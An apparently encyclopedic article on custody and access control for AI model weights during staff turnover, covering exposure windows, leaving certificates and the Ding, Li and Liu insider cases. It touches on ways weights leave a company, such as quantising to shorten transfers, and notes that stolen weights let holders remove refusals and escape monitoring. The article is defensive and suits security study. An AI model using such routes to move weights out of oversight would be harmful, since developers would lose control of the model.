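# Custody and access control for model weights during staff turnover

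## Custody of model weights and staff turnover

Custody and access control for model weights is the branch of information security that deals with who is responsible for a trained AI model's files and who can access them. When staff resign, lose their jobs, change teams or finish a contract, the organisation has to reassign their responsibilities and revoke their access. Armies have had this problem with cryptographic keys, and laboratories with dangerous pathogens, since long before AI companies existed. Weights add a difficulty of their own because someone can copy them exactly and leave the originals in place.

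### What weights are and where the copies lie

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files. Running the model requires the weights, suitable computers and a description of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training, so one training run can leave many sets of files. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the released model.

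Model weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words.

RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and argued that this makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. An egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network) of ten megabits per second would stretch the transfer to more than 18 days, longer than a two-week notice period. But a thief could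 first shrink the file through quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. That could cut the file to a quarter of its size and the transfer to under five days. A network limit also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Model weights are stored in more places than the training cluster, the group of linked machines on which the developer trains the model. The servers that answer users' requests also need the weights, and developers often rent those servers from cloud companies. Researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights in 2025, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, though she expected companies to scale this back. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which criticises the AI company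 Anthropic over its published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. If so, an engineer leaving the cloud company may matter as much as one leaving the developer, and the developer's personnel office may never learn that the cloud company's engineer has left.

Far fewer people need to read the weight files than need to use the model. RAND observed that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface between users and the weights. A researcher sends an input and gets back a result while the files stay where they are. Engineers who move weights between clusters or repair the storage may need more access than the interface provides.

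In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, illustrates how the number of people with full read access affects the risk of a leak. Suppose a chief executive is 98% confident that each of 50 employees with this access will not leak the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. The 98% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation assumes that the employees act independently.

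Turnover makes a leak more likely. If ten of the 50 leave each year, and the company replaces them but forgets to remove their access, 80 people can read the weights after three years and the chance of no leak falls to about 20%. Removing access promptly keeps the number at 50 at any one time and lowers the risk, but not to what it would be without turnover, because all 80 people had some time to make a copy.

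### Custody and access

A custodian is the named person responsible for an asset, its copies and the record of who has access to it. A person has access to model weights if an account, key, device or approval right lets them read, run, copy or alter the files, even if nobody intended it. A custodian may have no personal access, and most people with access are not custodians.

Custody and access control can each fail while the other works. For example, a researcher might copy a checkpoint into a separate storage area for an experiment and then take a job elsewhere. If the company closes her account the evening she leaves, access control has worked in her case. But the copy remains, and a dozen colleagues and several automated programs can still read it. None of the remaining staff is responsible for deleting it, and perhaps none of them knows it exists.

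A departing custodian may complete a handover, which is the recorded transfer of responsibility from one custodian to the next, with a check of what is transferred. The successor's name then goes into the custody record, the log of which copies exist, where they are, who is responsible for them and when that changed. But if the former custodian's storage key still works, he can still open the files, even though the record correctly shows the successor as the only custodian.

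During a handover, checking the list of weight copies against what is in storage deserves more attention than signing for the copies. A successor who signs without checking inherits every omission in the list, and the person best able to explain an omission is about to leave.

A report of "access to a model" can mean that someone used the model or that someone copied its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, according to Fortune (2026). About 40 companies had access to the model, and David Lindner, the security chief of another firm, estimated that this probably meant thousands of people. Anthropic's statement concerned access to the model, not a copy of its weights. Someone who could only send questions to a model on the company's servers loses access after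 leaving, once the company closes the account, but someone who has copied the weights still has the model.

### Leavers, movers and the exposure window

A leaver is an employee or contractor who stops working for the organisation. A mover stays but changes role or team. Both cases require revocation, which means removing the person's accounts, keys, devices and approval rights, but a mover loses only those that belonged to the old job.

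The exposure window is the time between the end of a person's need for access and the removal of the last access that still works. If the need ends on day *n*, and the organisation closes the person's various routes to the weights on days *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, then

exposure window = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …) − *n*,

or zero if every route had already closed by day *n*. The maximum is the important part of the formula. Closing nine routes out of ten on time does not shorten the window by a single day if the tenth stays open.

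Suppose an engineer finishes her work on a model on 1 March and leaves the company on 14 March. The company disables her main account that day, and her personnel file records no problems with her departure. But a storage key she created for a script keeps working until 30 April. Her exposure window is 60 days, including 13 while she was still an employee. The company would find neither figure by comparing her last day with the date it closed her account.

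Movers are easy to miss because their accounts stay in use. The personnel office can close a leaver's account on the last day, but a mover still needs the account, with new rights added. The new manager has good reason to request those rights quickly, while nobody has an equally pressing reason to request the removal of the old ones. The old team may even want them kept for a few weeks in case a question comes up. After two or three moves, one person can hold the access of several jobs, with an exposure window still open for each previous job. Without a fixed review date, those windows may stay open until the person leaves, and the company then has to find access routes that its current managers never granted.

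Accumulated rights can also undermine the many controls that assume separate people hold separate powers. An employee who used to approve requests for a set of weights, and whose new job involves making such requests, may be able to approve their own unless the system blocks it.

### The three periods of a departure

Before giving notice, an employee may know they are leaving when the employer does not. Controls that start with a resignation letter are useless during this period, but controls that apply to everyone every day can work. These are least privilege, which gives each person only the access their job needs and only for as long as the job needs it; two-party approval, which requires a second authorised person to approve actions such as accessing weights; egress limits; and logs that somebody reads. They also slow down honest staff, which is why companies find them the hardest controls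 to keep.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how long this period can be. According to court records cited in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), he removed confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, many months before he resigned. The exposure window starts only when the need for access ends, so even a window of zero would not have prevented this copying, and a company with a perfect revocation record can still have lost the asset.

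Between notice and an employee's last day, the employer can limit the employee's access to what the handover requires, check the logs for unusual copying in the preceding months, collect devices and appoint the next custodian. It can also ask for a leaving certificate, a signed statement that the employee has returned or deleted all property and files. The certificate creates a record and a legal duty, but it does not prove that the statement is true.

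During a notice period, securing the model weights can conflict with handing over knowledge about them. The person leaving is often the one who knows where stray copies are, and may need access to systems to show them to a successor. An employer that revokes all access within the hour gains security but loses part of the handover. If it dismisses someone with immediate effect, there is no notice period, and the organisation has to reconstruct the list of copies from its own records. Whether it can do so depends on how well it kept the custody record beforehand.

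After a staff member's last day, none of their access should work. The useful controls at that point are to search for access that revocation missed, replace any shared passwords or keys the leaver knew, and set an alarm for attempts to use the old ones. Shared credentials have to be replaced because closing the leaver's own account does not disable them. If the leaver already has a copy of the weights, the remaining remedies are mostly legal, such as a demand for its return, a court order, or prosecution.

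### Why revocation cannot reach a copy

An organisation can change a stolen password and make every copy useless within minutes, because it controls the system that checks the password. It cannot revoke stolen weights this way, because a person who has a readable copy, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer again.

The developer loses its other protections at the same time. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris that monitoring users' requests no longer matters once somebody runs the model independently. The holder can also remove trained-in refusals with further training. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that safeguards become "effectively meaningless" for models whose weights are public.

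Encryption partly protects weights that a departing employee has copied. An encrypted copy is useless if only the organisation holds the key, so revoking the employee's access to the key protects the weights. But the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, and revocation does not protect against someone who could access the decrypted weights or who also copied the key.

The age of a checkpoint seems a poor reason to stop keeping track of it, even if better models soon replace it. Nevo thought that how much value stolen weights lose depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries the advantage fades, though he thought theft could still put an attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. If the worry is that someone will use a dangerous capability to cause harm, a better model elsewhere doesn't remove that capability from the stolen one.

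Weights, code, documents and staff memory raise different problems, and protecting one does not protect the others. RAND regarded architecture as harder to secure than weights because the information is much smaller, many more people need it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Thiergart pointed out that algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work better, can be just a couple of lines of code. An egress limit that holds back terabytes will not stop them. Revoking access can prevent a leaver from opening a document again, but it cannot remove what the leaver remembers. Contracts and trade-secret law can restrict the use of that knowledge, within limits.

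Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone there with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Under such an arrangement, employees who change teams can still see their old projects. In a response consistent with this account, OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights.

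### The record of leaks

RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. The clear case was LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023 for researchers to download, approving each one case by case, according to CyberScoop. The following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another. In a letter to Meta, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked how many researchers the company had approved and what safeguards it had used against redistribution. They also wrote that once such a model was public, it would always be available to people who meant to misuse it.

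The second leak came from a customer. VentureBeat reported that on or about 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that it was a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He did not say that this person was leaving or had left their job, and Mistral could not have revoked the account of someone who worked for another company. A watermark may help to trace a leaked copy, but it cannot help to recover it. Mensch left a comment under the post suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", and does not seem to have tried to recover the model.

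The LLaMA and Miqu leaks reveal little about how well a determined company can guard its weights. Nevo noted that Meta had given LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway, and that Mistral had also been lax with Miqu. The two cases do show that a developer cannot control copies that other people hold, and that publication is permanent.

No leak reported by late October 2026 appears to involve a departing staff member taking a frontier model's weights. However, a company may not notice that its weights were copied, or may notice and not disclose it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The delay suggests that Anthropic takes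 the risk of theft seriously, but it is not evidence that a theft occurred.

The departures that have reached the courts or the press concern assets other than model weights. Ding's conviction concerned trade secrets about chips and data-centre software. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). xAI has accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of copying files before he resigned.

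## Google and xAI: files copied before resignation

Of the departures that have reached the courts, only Linwei Ding's has led to a criminal conviction. It is also the best documented, most fully in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which gives dates for almost every step from his first upload to the FBI's searches. A jury has since found that Ding stole trade secrets, but its verdict does not confirm every detail of the indictment. The account of what he told Google and how Google reacted is still the prosecutors' version. The case against Xuechen Li, formerly of xAI, rests on allegations that no court is known to have tested at trial.

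### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that manages the company's AI data centres. Part of his job was to get efficient performance from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the calculation in training. The job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the data centres and the models that ran in them.

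The trade secrets in the indictment concern hardware and its supporting software rather than models. They include designs for Google's own AI chips, details of its GPU systems, and software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The indictment puts the number of files he took at more than 1,000. During the trial, prosecutors put it at more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages. By any of these counts, the files were probably tiny compared with a set of model weights, and an egress limit would hardly have slowed their transfer.

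The indictment gives this sequence:

- 21 May 2022: Ding began to upload confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account. He went on doing so from time to time until 2 May 2023.
- 13 June 2022: He began to receive emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, about an offer to become its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month.
- 30 May 2023: By this date he had founded a company of his own in China, Zhisuan, and he applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups.
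- 24 November 2023: He presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. He had told Google about neither company.
- 2 December 2023: While in China, he uploaded more files from Google's network, this time to a second personal account. Google detected the upload.
- 8 December 2023: He told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's non-public information.
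- 14 December 2023: He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.
- 26 December 2023: He resigned by email and gave 5 January as his last day.
- 29 December 2023: Google learned of the Beijing presentation, suspended his network access and locked his laptop remotely. It then searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023.
- 4 January 2024: Google's security staff collected his work laptop and phone from his home.
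- 6 January 2024: The FBI searched the home, one day before his flight. A week later it searched the two cloud accounts and found more than 1,000 confidential files in the first.

Google noticed Ding's December upload within six days, but took 587 days to find the first of his earlier uploads, which contained the trade secrets. He had copied those files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection, and had arranged to look as though he was at the office when he was in China. Google logged its employees' file transfers, so the evidence was probably in its records all along, but the company seems to have looked for it only after hearing about the presentation in Beijing. A search of his full history on 8 December, when Google already knew of one suspicious upload, could have ended his access three weeks sooner, though it would not have brought back the files.

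The statement he signed on 8 December included the words "I have permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies of such information". The FBI found the files in his first account 36 days later. After the verdict, the US Department of Justice said Ding had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them at least five days after signing. If he did so from his personal cloud account, as seems likely, Google could not have stopped him by closing his work account.

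### Conviction, partial acquittal and sentence

The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected with it.

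Judge Vince Chhabria later acquitted Ding on the espionage counts, but the seven theft convictions stood. The prosecution had to show what Ding intended or knew when he copied the trade secrets, between May 2022 and April 2023. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

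On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each count of theft carried a maximum of ten years. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, but the judge considered that too little for the seriousness of the crime, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

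The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions can pressure a foreign company that was not a defendant in the criminal trial, but these came almost three years after Ding resigned.

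### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 after a doctorate at Stanford, according to TechNadu's *Elon Musk’s xAI Files Lawsuit Against Former Engineer*. He was one of xAI's first engineers. The company sued him on 28 August 2025, and the following account of his departure comes from xAI.

Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares in the weeks before he left, though reports of the complaint disagree on the dates. NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* describes sales of $4.7 million in June and another $2 million in July, whereas TechNadu describes a single sale to xAI, completed on 25 July. xAI alleges that on 25 July, the day the money became available, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to at least one personal system, and that he tried to disguise what he had done.

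He resigned on 28 July to take a job at OpenAI. He also signed a leaving certificate, on 1 August according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, or on the day he resigned according to NTD. xAI claims that the certificate was false. The company says it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of its logs.

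xAI alleges in its complaint that when it confronted Li, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Such an admission would be strong evidence, but the public currently knows of it mainly through xAI, which is suing him. Its exact wording also matters, because an engineer can admit to copying files without admitting that each one was a trade secret.

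xAI describes the stolen material as confidential information about "cutting-edge AI technologies" superior to those in ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI* (2025). That could cover many kinds of file, but it is not a claim that Li took the weights of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Within days of suing Li, xAI asked Judge Rita Lin for an emergency order to stop him from joining OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *xAI seeks emergency order blocking ex-engineer from joining OpenAI* (2025). The FBI has reportedly investigated Li, but no court is known to have convicted him or found him liable. The later rulings in favour of OpenAI came in a separate lawsuit and did not decide xAI's claims against him.

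### Copying while access is valid

Google revoked Ding's access a week before his last day, so his exposure window was zero, or three days if his need for access ended when he resigned. He had copied the trade secrets long before then. If xAI's account is true, Li copied files three days before he resigned, so closing his accounts the minute he resigned would not have prevented the copying either.

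The two cases look alike in this respect but differ greatly in their timing:

| | Ding | Li (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| First copying | 21 May 2022 | 25 July 2025 |
| Resignation | 26 December 2023 | 28 July 2025 |
| Days from first copying to resignation | 584 | 3 |
| Company finds the copying | 29 December 2023 | 11 August 2025 |
| Days from first copying to discovery | 587 | 17 |

The difference affects how well a common precaution works, which is to check a leaver's recent activity. Suppose a company reviews the last 30 days of logs whenever somebody resigns. In Li's case, the review would have covered the alleged copying, and xAI could have confronted him on 28 July rather than two weeks later. In Ding's case, it would have gone back only to 26 November 2023, so it would have found the December upload, which Google already knew about, but none of the files from 2022 and early 2023. To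 find those, the review has to cover all the logs the company has, and the company has to have kept them that long. That seems worth the effort for people with access to something as valuable as weights.

Even a perfect review finds a copy only after somebody has made it, but finding it within days can still let investigators seize a laptop or ask for a court order before the files spread. The FBI reached Ding's home with one day to spare, and it might not have done so if Google had heard about the Beijing presentation two weeks later.

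Least privilege would not have stopped Ding either. According to the US Department of Justice, Google gave access to the trade secrets only to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one. Limiting access reduces the number of people who can steal a file, but not how much each of them can steal. Someone whose job is to move checkpoints between clusters could likewise steal weights despite least privilege. Two-party approval would at least apply when someone tries to copy the files, though it has weaknesses too.

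There were possible warning signs before both departures. Ding had an outside job, but he hid it, and Google's employment agreement already prohibited competing work. Li's share sale was visible to xAI if, as TechNadu reported, the company bought the shares. But many honest employees sell shares to buy a house or pay taxes, so treating them all as suspects would be unfair and would produce mostly false alarms. A large sale might justify a routine check of the logs, but not cutting off the employee's access.

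### What a signature is worth

Ding's statement of 8 December was false if the indictment is right about what the FBI found, and xAI says Li's certificate was also false. A leaving certificate is weak because the employer has to take the employee's word about storage that only the employee can see, and an employee who has taken files has a reason to lie. Google could inspect its own network and the laptop it had issued, but it had no right to search Ding's personal accounts, and the FBI needed a warrant to search them.

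A leaving certificate can prompt honest employees to check for work files they may still have, for example on an old phone. It can also help the company in court if an employee was dishonest. The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is for breach of Li's confidentiality agreement and leaving certificate, and the fourth is for fraud. Someone who has signed a certificate also has trouble arguing later that they misunderstood the rules.

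A signed certificate is more useful if the employer checks its logs before accepting it. If xAI's dates are right, and Li signed on 1 August, traces of the copying had already been in its logs for a week. The company could have asked him about particular transfers before accepting his signature. He would have had to explain them, return the files, or tell a lie that the company could recognise. For model weights, the certificate could include the list of copies checked at the handover. These checks would not reveal a copy on a private disk that left no trace in the logs.

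Google's experience also suggests that a signed statement can do harm if it leads a company to end an inquiry too early. On 8 December Google knew about an upload and had Ding's explanation and promise. It went no further, and Ding kept his access for another three weeks. The company may have had other reasons for stopping there, but the indictment gives none.

### Reasonable measures

US federal law defines a trade secret the same way for criminal and civil cases. The information must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Unpublished weights seem to meet the first condition easily. The second depends on how the company has protected them, so a company that guards its weights carelessly can lose the legal remedy as well as the files.

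The indictment lists the security measures Google had in place while Ding was uploading files. Google had guards and badge readers, required two-factor authentication, and allowed only identified devices onto its network. It logged file transfers, monitored certain data leaving the network, and restricted the most sensitive information to particular staff. Employees took security training and signed an agreement not to keep confidential documents after leaving.

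His lawyers argued at trial that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae. The Straits Times reported that they also argued the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The jury rejected the defence. Its verdict fits the wording of the law, which requires owners to take reasonable measures, even if those measures fail. A theft alone cannot prove that the measures were inadequate, because the law would then not protect any secret that had been stolen.

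The defence argument still matters to anyone who looks after weights, because a jury might accept it from an engineer at a company where hundreds of people could read the files and nobody had kept a list of them. A good custody record would be evidence that the company had taken care.

xAI has pleaded measures of its own in the related suit against OpenAI. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, an analysis by a law firm, they include limiting Grok's code to a small group of engineers and executives, restricting transfers out of the company, watching for unusual downloads, and requiring leaving certificates. The certificate therefore counts towards xAI's case that it protected its secrets, even though xAI also says that Li broke his almost immediately.

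A company that wins under the civil statute can obtain damages and a court order against using or disclosing the secret. An order is most useful while only one person has the files. Under the statute, a judge can keep someone out of a new job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what that person knows. This protects engineers who take only their experience with them, and it means that a former employer who wants to block a move needs to find evidence, such as logs, quickly.

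### When the new employer is liable

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to get at its secrets, and that it had targeted Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they could reach xAI's code, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI replied, in OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike*, that the complaint did not allege that OpenAI itself had acquired, used or even known about the secrets.

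In a direct claim against a new employer, the former employer has to show that the new one acquired, used or disclosed the secret when it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it improperly. Persuading an employee to break a duty of secrecy also counts as improper. The new employer is not liable just because a recruit arrives with stolen files on a private laptop.

Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. xAI did so, and on 15 June 2026 she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI can appeal but cannot file it again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The judge wrote that xAI had "failed to sufficiently allege a connection" between OpenAI and the alleged taking, as quoted in Engadget's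 *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*.

Lin said that xAI had treated interview questions about a candidate's past work as requests for trade secrets (Asan, 2026, *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*). She also saw nothing to indicate that Li had given OpenAI information about xAI during his interview. Her distinction seems right. Employers ask experienced candidates what they have worked on, and if the question alone created liability, hardly anyone could move between AI companies.

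On a motion to dismiss, the judge asks whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would make the defendant liable. The ruling is therefore not a finding that Li took nothing or that xAI's secrets never reached OpenAI. Press reports say xAI failed to prove its case, but the suit had not reached the stage where proof is required. The ruling does show how hard such a suit is to start, because evidence that a rival has used a secret is usually in the rival's own messages and code, and the plaintiff can generally demand those only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Until then, a company may know almost nothing about where its files went, even if it knows a good deal about how they left.

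The suit against Li does not depend on that connection. Its claims concern his own copying and signature, and xAI's logs and the certificate bear directly on them.

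## Apple: access that outlasted employment

Apple accuses a former engineer of taking files after he had left the company, whereas Ding and, according to xAI, Li copied files while they still had permission to open them. Apple's lawsuit, filed in California on 10 July 2026, names as defendants OpenAI, its hardware company io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan (Apple, 2026). Liu worked on iPhone electronics for eight years and left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Tan led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. OpenAI denies the allegations, both men have given innocent explanations, and no court has decided who is right.

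The disputed files are hardware documents, such as circuit designs, test procedures and plans for unreleased products, and nobody in the case claims that anyone took model weights. An engineer can learn a circuit design by reading it and describe it to a friend, whereas using weights requires a copy of very large files. But people also reach weights through laptops, accounts, shared storage and colleagues, and Apple's complaint describes a failure involving each.

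### The laptop

Apple alleges that Liu kept at least one company laptop, which he had authenticated to Apple's network. Within hours of leaving, he told Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer". According to Apple, he planned to use it to look up confidential information that evening.

Checking returned devices against a list of those issued should have caught this. Apple requires leavers to hand in their laptops and phones, and it contacted Liu to confirm that he had done so, but he did not answer. If Apple depended on his answer, that was the weakness, because a good inventory would have shown whether anything was missing. Liu's word "another" suggests that he had more than one machine, in which case a form with a single box for "laptop returned" could have been filled in correctly even if he kept the second.

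An employer can also block a missing laptop from its network and lock it remotely, as Google did with Ding's. The complaint does not mention Apple doing either. For protecting model weights, blocking the laptop may matter more than recovering it, because even a laptop without enough space for a frontier model can contain an access key to the storage where the model is kept.

OpenAI argues that Apple escorts departing employees out so quickly that they may have no time to return devices, move files back or complete a handover, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has rejected Apple’s allegations that former employees misappropriated trade secrets*. That could explain why someone left a laptop at home on their last day, but not why they ignored Apple's messages about it.

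### The exit interview

Apple also asked Liu to attend an exit interview and sign a reminder of his confidentiality duties, but he did not respond to that either. The exit procedure failed because it depended on Liu's cooperation, and he no longer had much reason to cooperate. Li, by contrast, did sign a certificate for xAI, although it was false.

The missing signature probably did little to weaken Apple's legal position, because Liu had signed an agreement as a condition of his employment that barred him from taking confidential documents when he left. But Apple lost the chance to ask him about his devices and files. It could have treated his silence as a reason to block every device in his name and search the logs within a day or two.

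Apple alleges that OpenAI prepared recruits for these procedures. It says that Tan and his colleagues shared an internal Apple document on departures, marked "Need to Know", and that OpenAI told recruits they "won't sign anything at the exit interview". Tan says that the checklist he kept was not confidential. Either way, a large company has to explain its leaving procedure to many managers, so it can hardly expect the procedure to stay secret. An automatic block on missing laptops works just as well against someone who has read the procedure.

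### The network storage

On or around 9 February, 18 days after his last day, Liu discovered that he could still open Apple's network storage, a cloud system hosted by another company. Apple alleges that he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI. One compilation ran to more than a thousand pages.

Apple says that it disables storage access when employees leave, which should have prevented this, and blames a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug". It does not explain the bug in the complaint, though it says that Liu failed to delete "the program that allowed the access". The program may have stayed signed in after Apple closed his account, but this is a guess.

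OpenAI's public reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), calls such leftover access a common problem caused by Apple's poor management of departures, but gives no figures. Apple acknowledges that the bug affected a few other users, but says its server logs show no sign that they took anything. On either account, Apple believed it had removed access that still worked.

Apple could have found the bug by testing for it. After closing an account, security staff can try to sign in with it from a device the leaver used. They can also compare the storage system's log with the list of leavers every day and treat any match as an alarm. Apple had server logs, but it found the bug while investigating internal messages, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026).

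Liu's exposure window was at least 18 days, and several weeks longer if Apple is right about the downloads. He told a former colleague on 30 January that a folder had disappeared from his personal iCloud storage, but this did not shorten the window because he could still access the network storage. A window this long could be enough to copy out a whole model's weights, even under a strict egress limit. Such a limit helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes.

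Liu says that he opened Apple documents after leaving only to help former colleagues find files or answer questions about his old work. Apple disputes this. Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) quotes a 31 August filing in which Apple said that a first analysis of a MacBook handed over by Liu's lawyers showed he had used a downloaded circuit schematic in his work at OpenAI. Apple also said that others at OpenAI knew about his access, and that he had sent a colleague there instructions for destroying evidence. If a court accepts these claims, they would undermine Liu's explanation and help Apple show that OpenAI itself knew about the files.

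### The colleagues who stayed

Peng worked at Apple until 16 April, 84 days after Liu left, and then joined him at OpenAI. Apple alleges that Liu used Peng's work computer while it was connected to the company's network, and that she kept him informed about confidential projects and suppliers. It also alleges that he advised her on how to copy files without "trouble with the security team". Apple did not name Peng as a defendant in its complaint.

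Revoking Liu's access could not prevent this, because Peng's access was valid and she needed it for her job. Apple says it opens project files only to employees working on the project. This would have limited what Peng could read, but she could still have passed on anything she read. The remaining controls are a new identity check before someone opens a sensitive file, which makes a borrowed computer less useful, and a review of unusual downloads. Neither stops an employee from describing her work in a private message. Weights are easier to protect in this respect because an insider has to copy the files to pass them on.

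OpenAI has published messages that show another kind of help, with Apple employees asking Liu for information. On his last day, he and a colleague looked for a way to transfer what seems to have been about 200 gigabytes of files, and the colleague found a 64-gigabyte drive. The copying continued the next morning through AirDrop, which sends files wirelessly between Apple devices. The colleague planned to finish before pressing a button in Workday, the personnel system, apparently to record Liu's departure. If revoking Liu's access depended on that button, the handover was delaying the revocation.

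The colleague also used a laptop signed in to Liu's iCloud account until 30 January. Liu warned him that messages about Liu's new job might appear on it, so this put OpenAI's information at risk too. Apple employees were still asking Liu technical questions in mid-February and on 5 March. In the 5 March conversation, one person called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

These messages support Liu's claim that colleagues wanted his help. They do not show anyone asking him to download dozens of files, and OpenAI chose which messages to publish. Even if Apple wins, the messages show how a poor handover can give honest employees a reason to discuss confidential work with someone at a competitor. At an AI company, employees might ask a former colleague where an old checkpoint is stored or which key opens it.

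### A transition period or an immediate exit

Tan told his bosses in late 2023 that he was leaving. Apple let him stay through February 2024 to manage the transition, which The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’* describes as a rare move. When OpenAI hired Paul Meade, the head of Apple's smart-glasses work, in June 2026, Apple made him leave quickly, with no transition period, according to people familiar with the matter.

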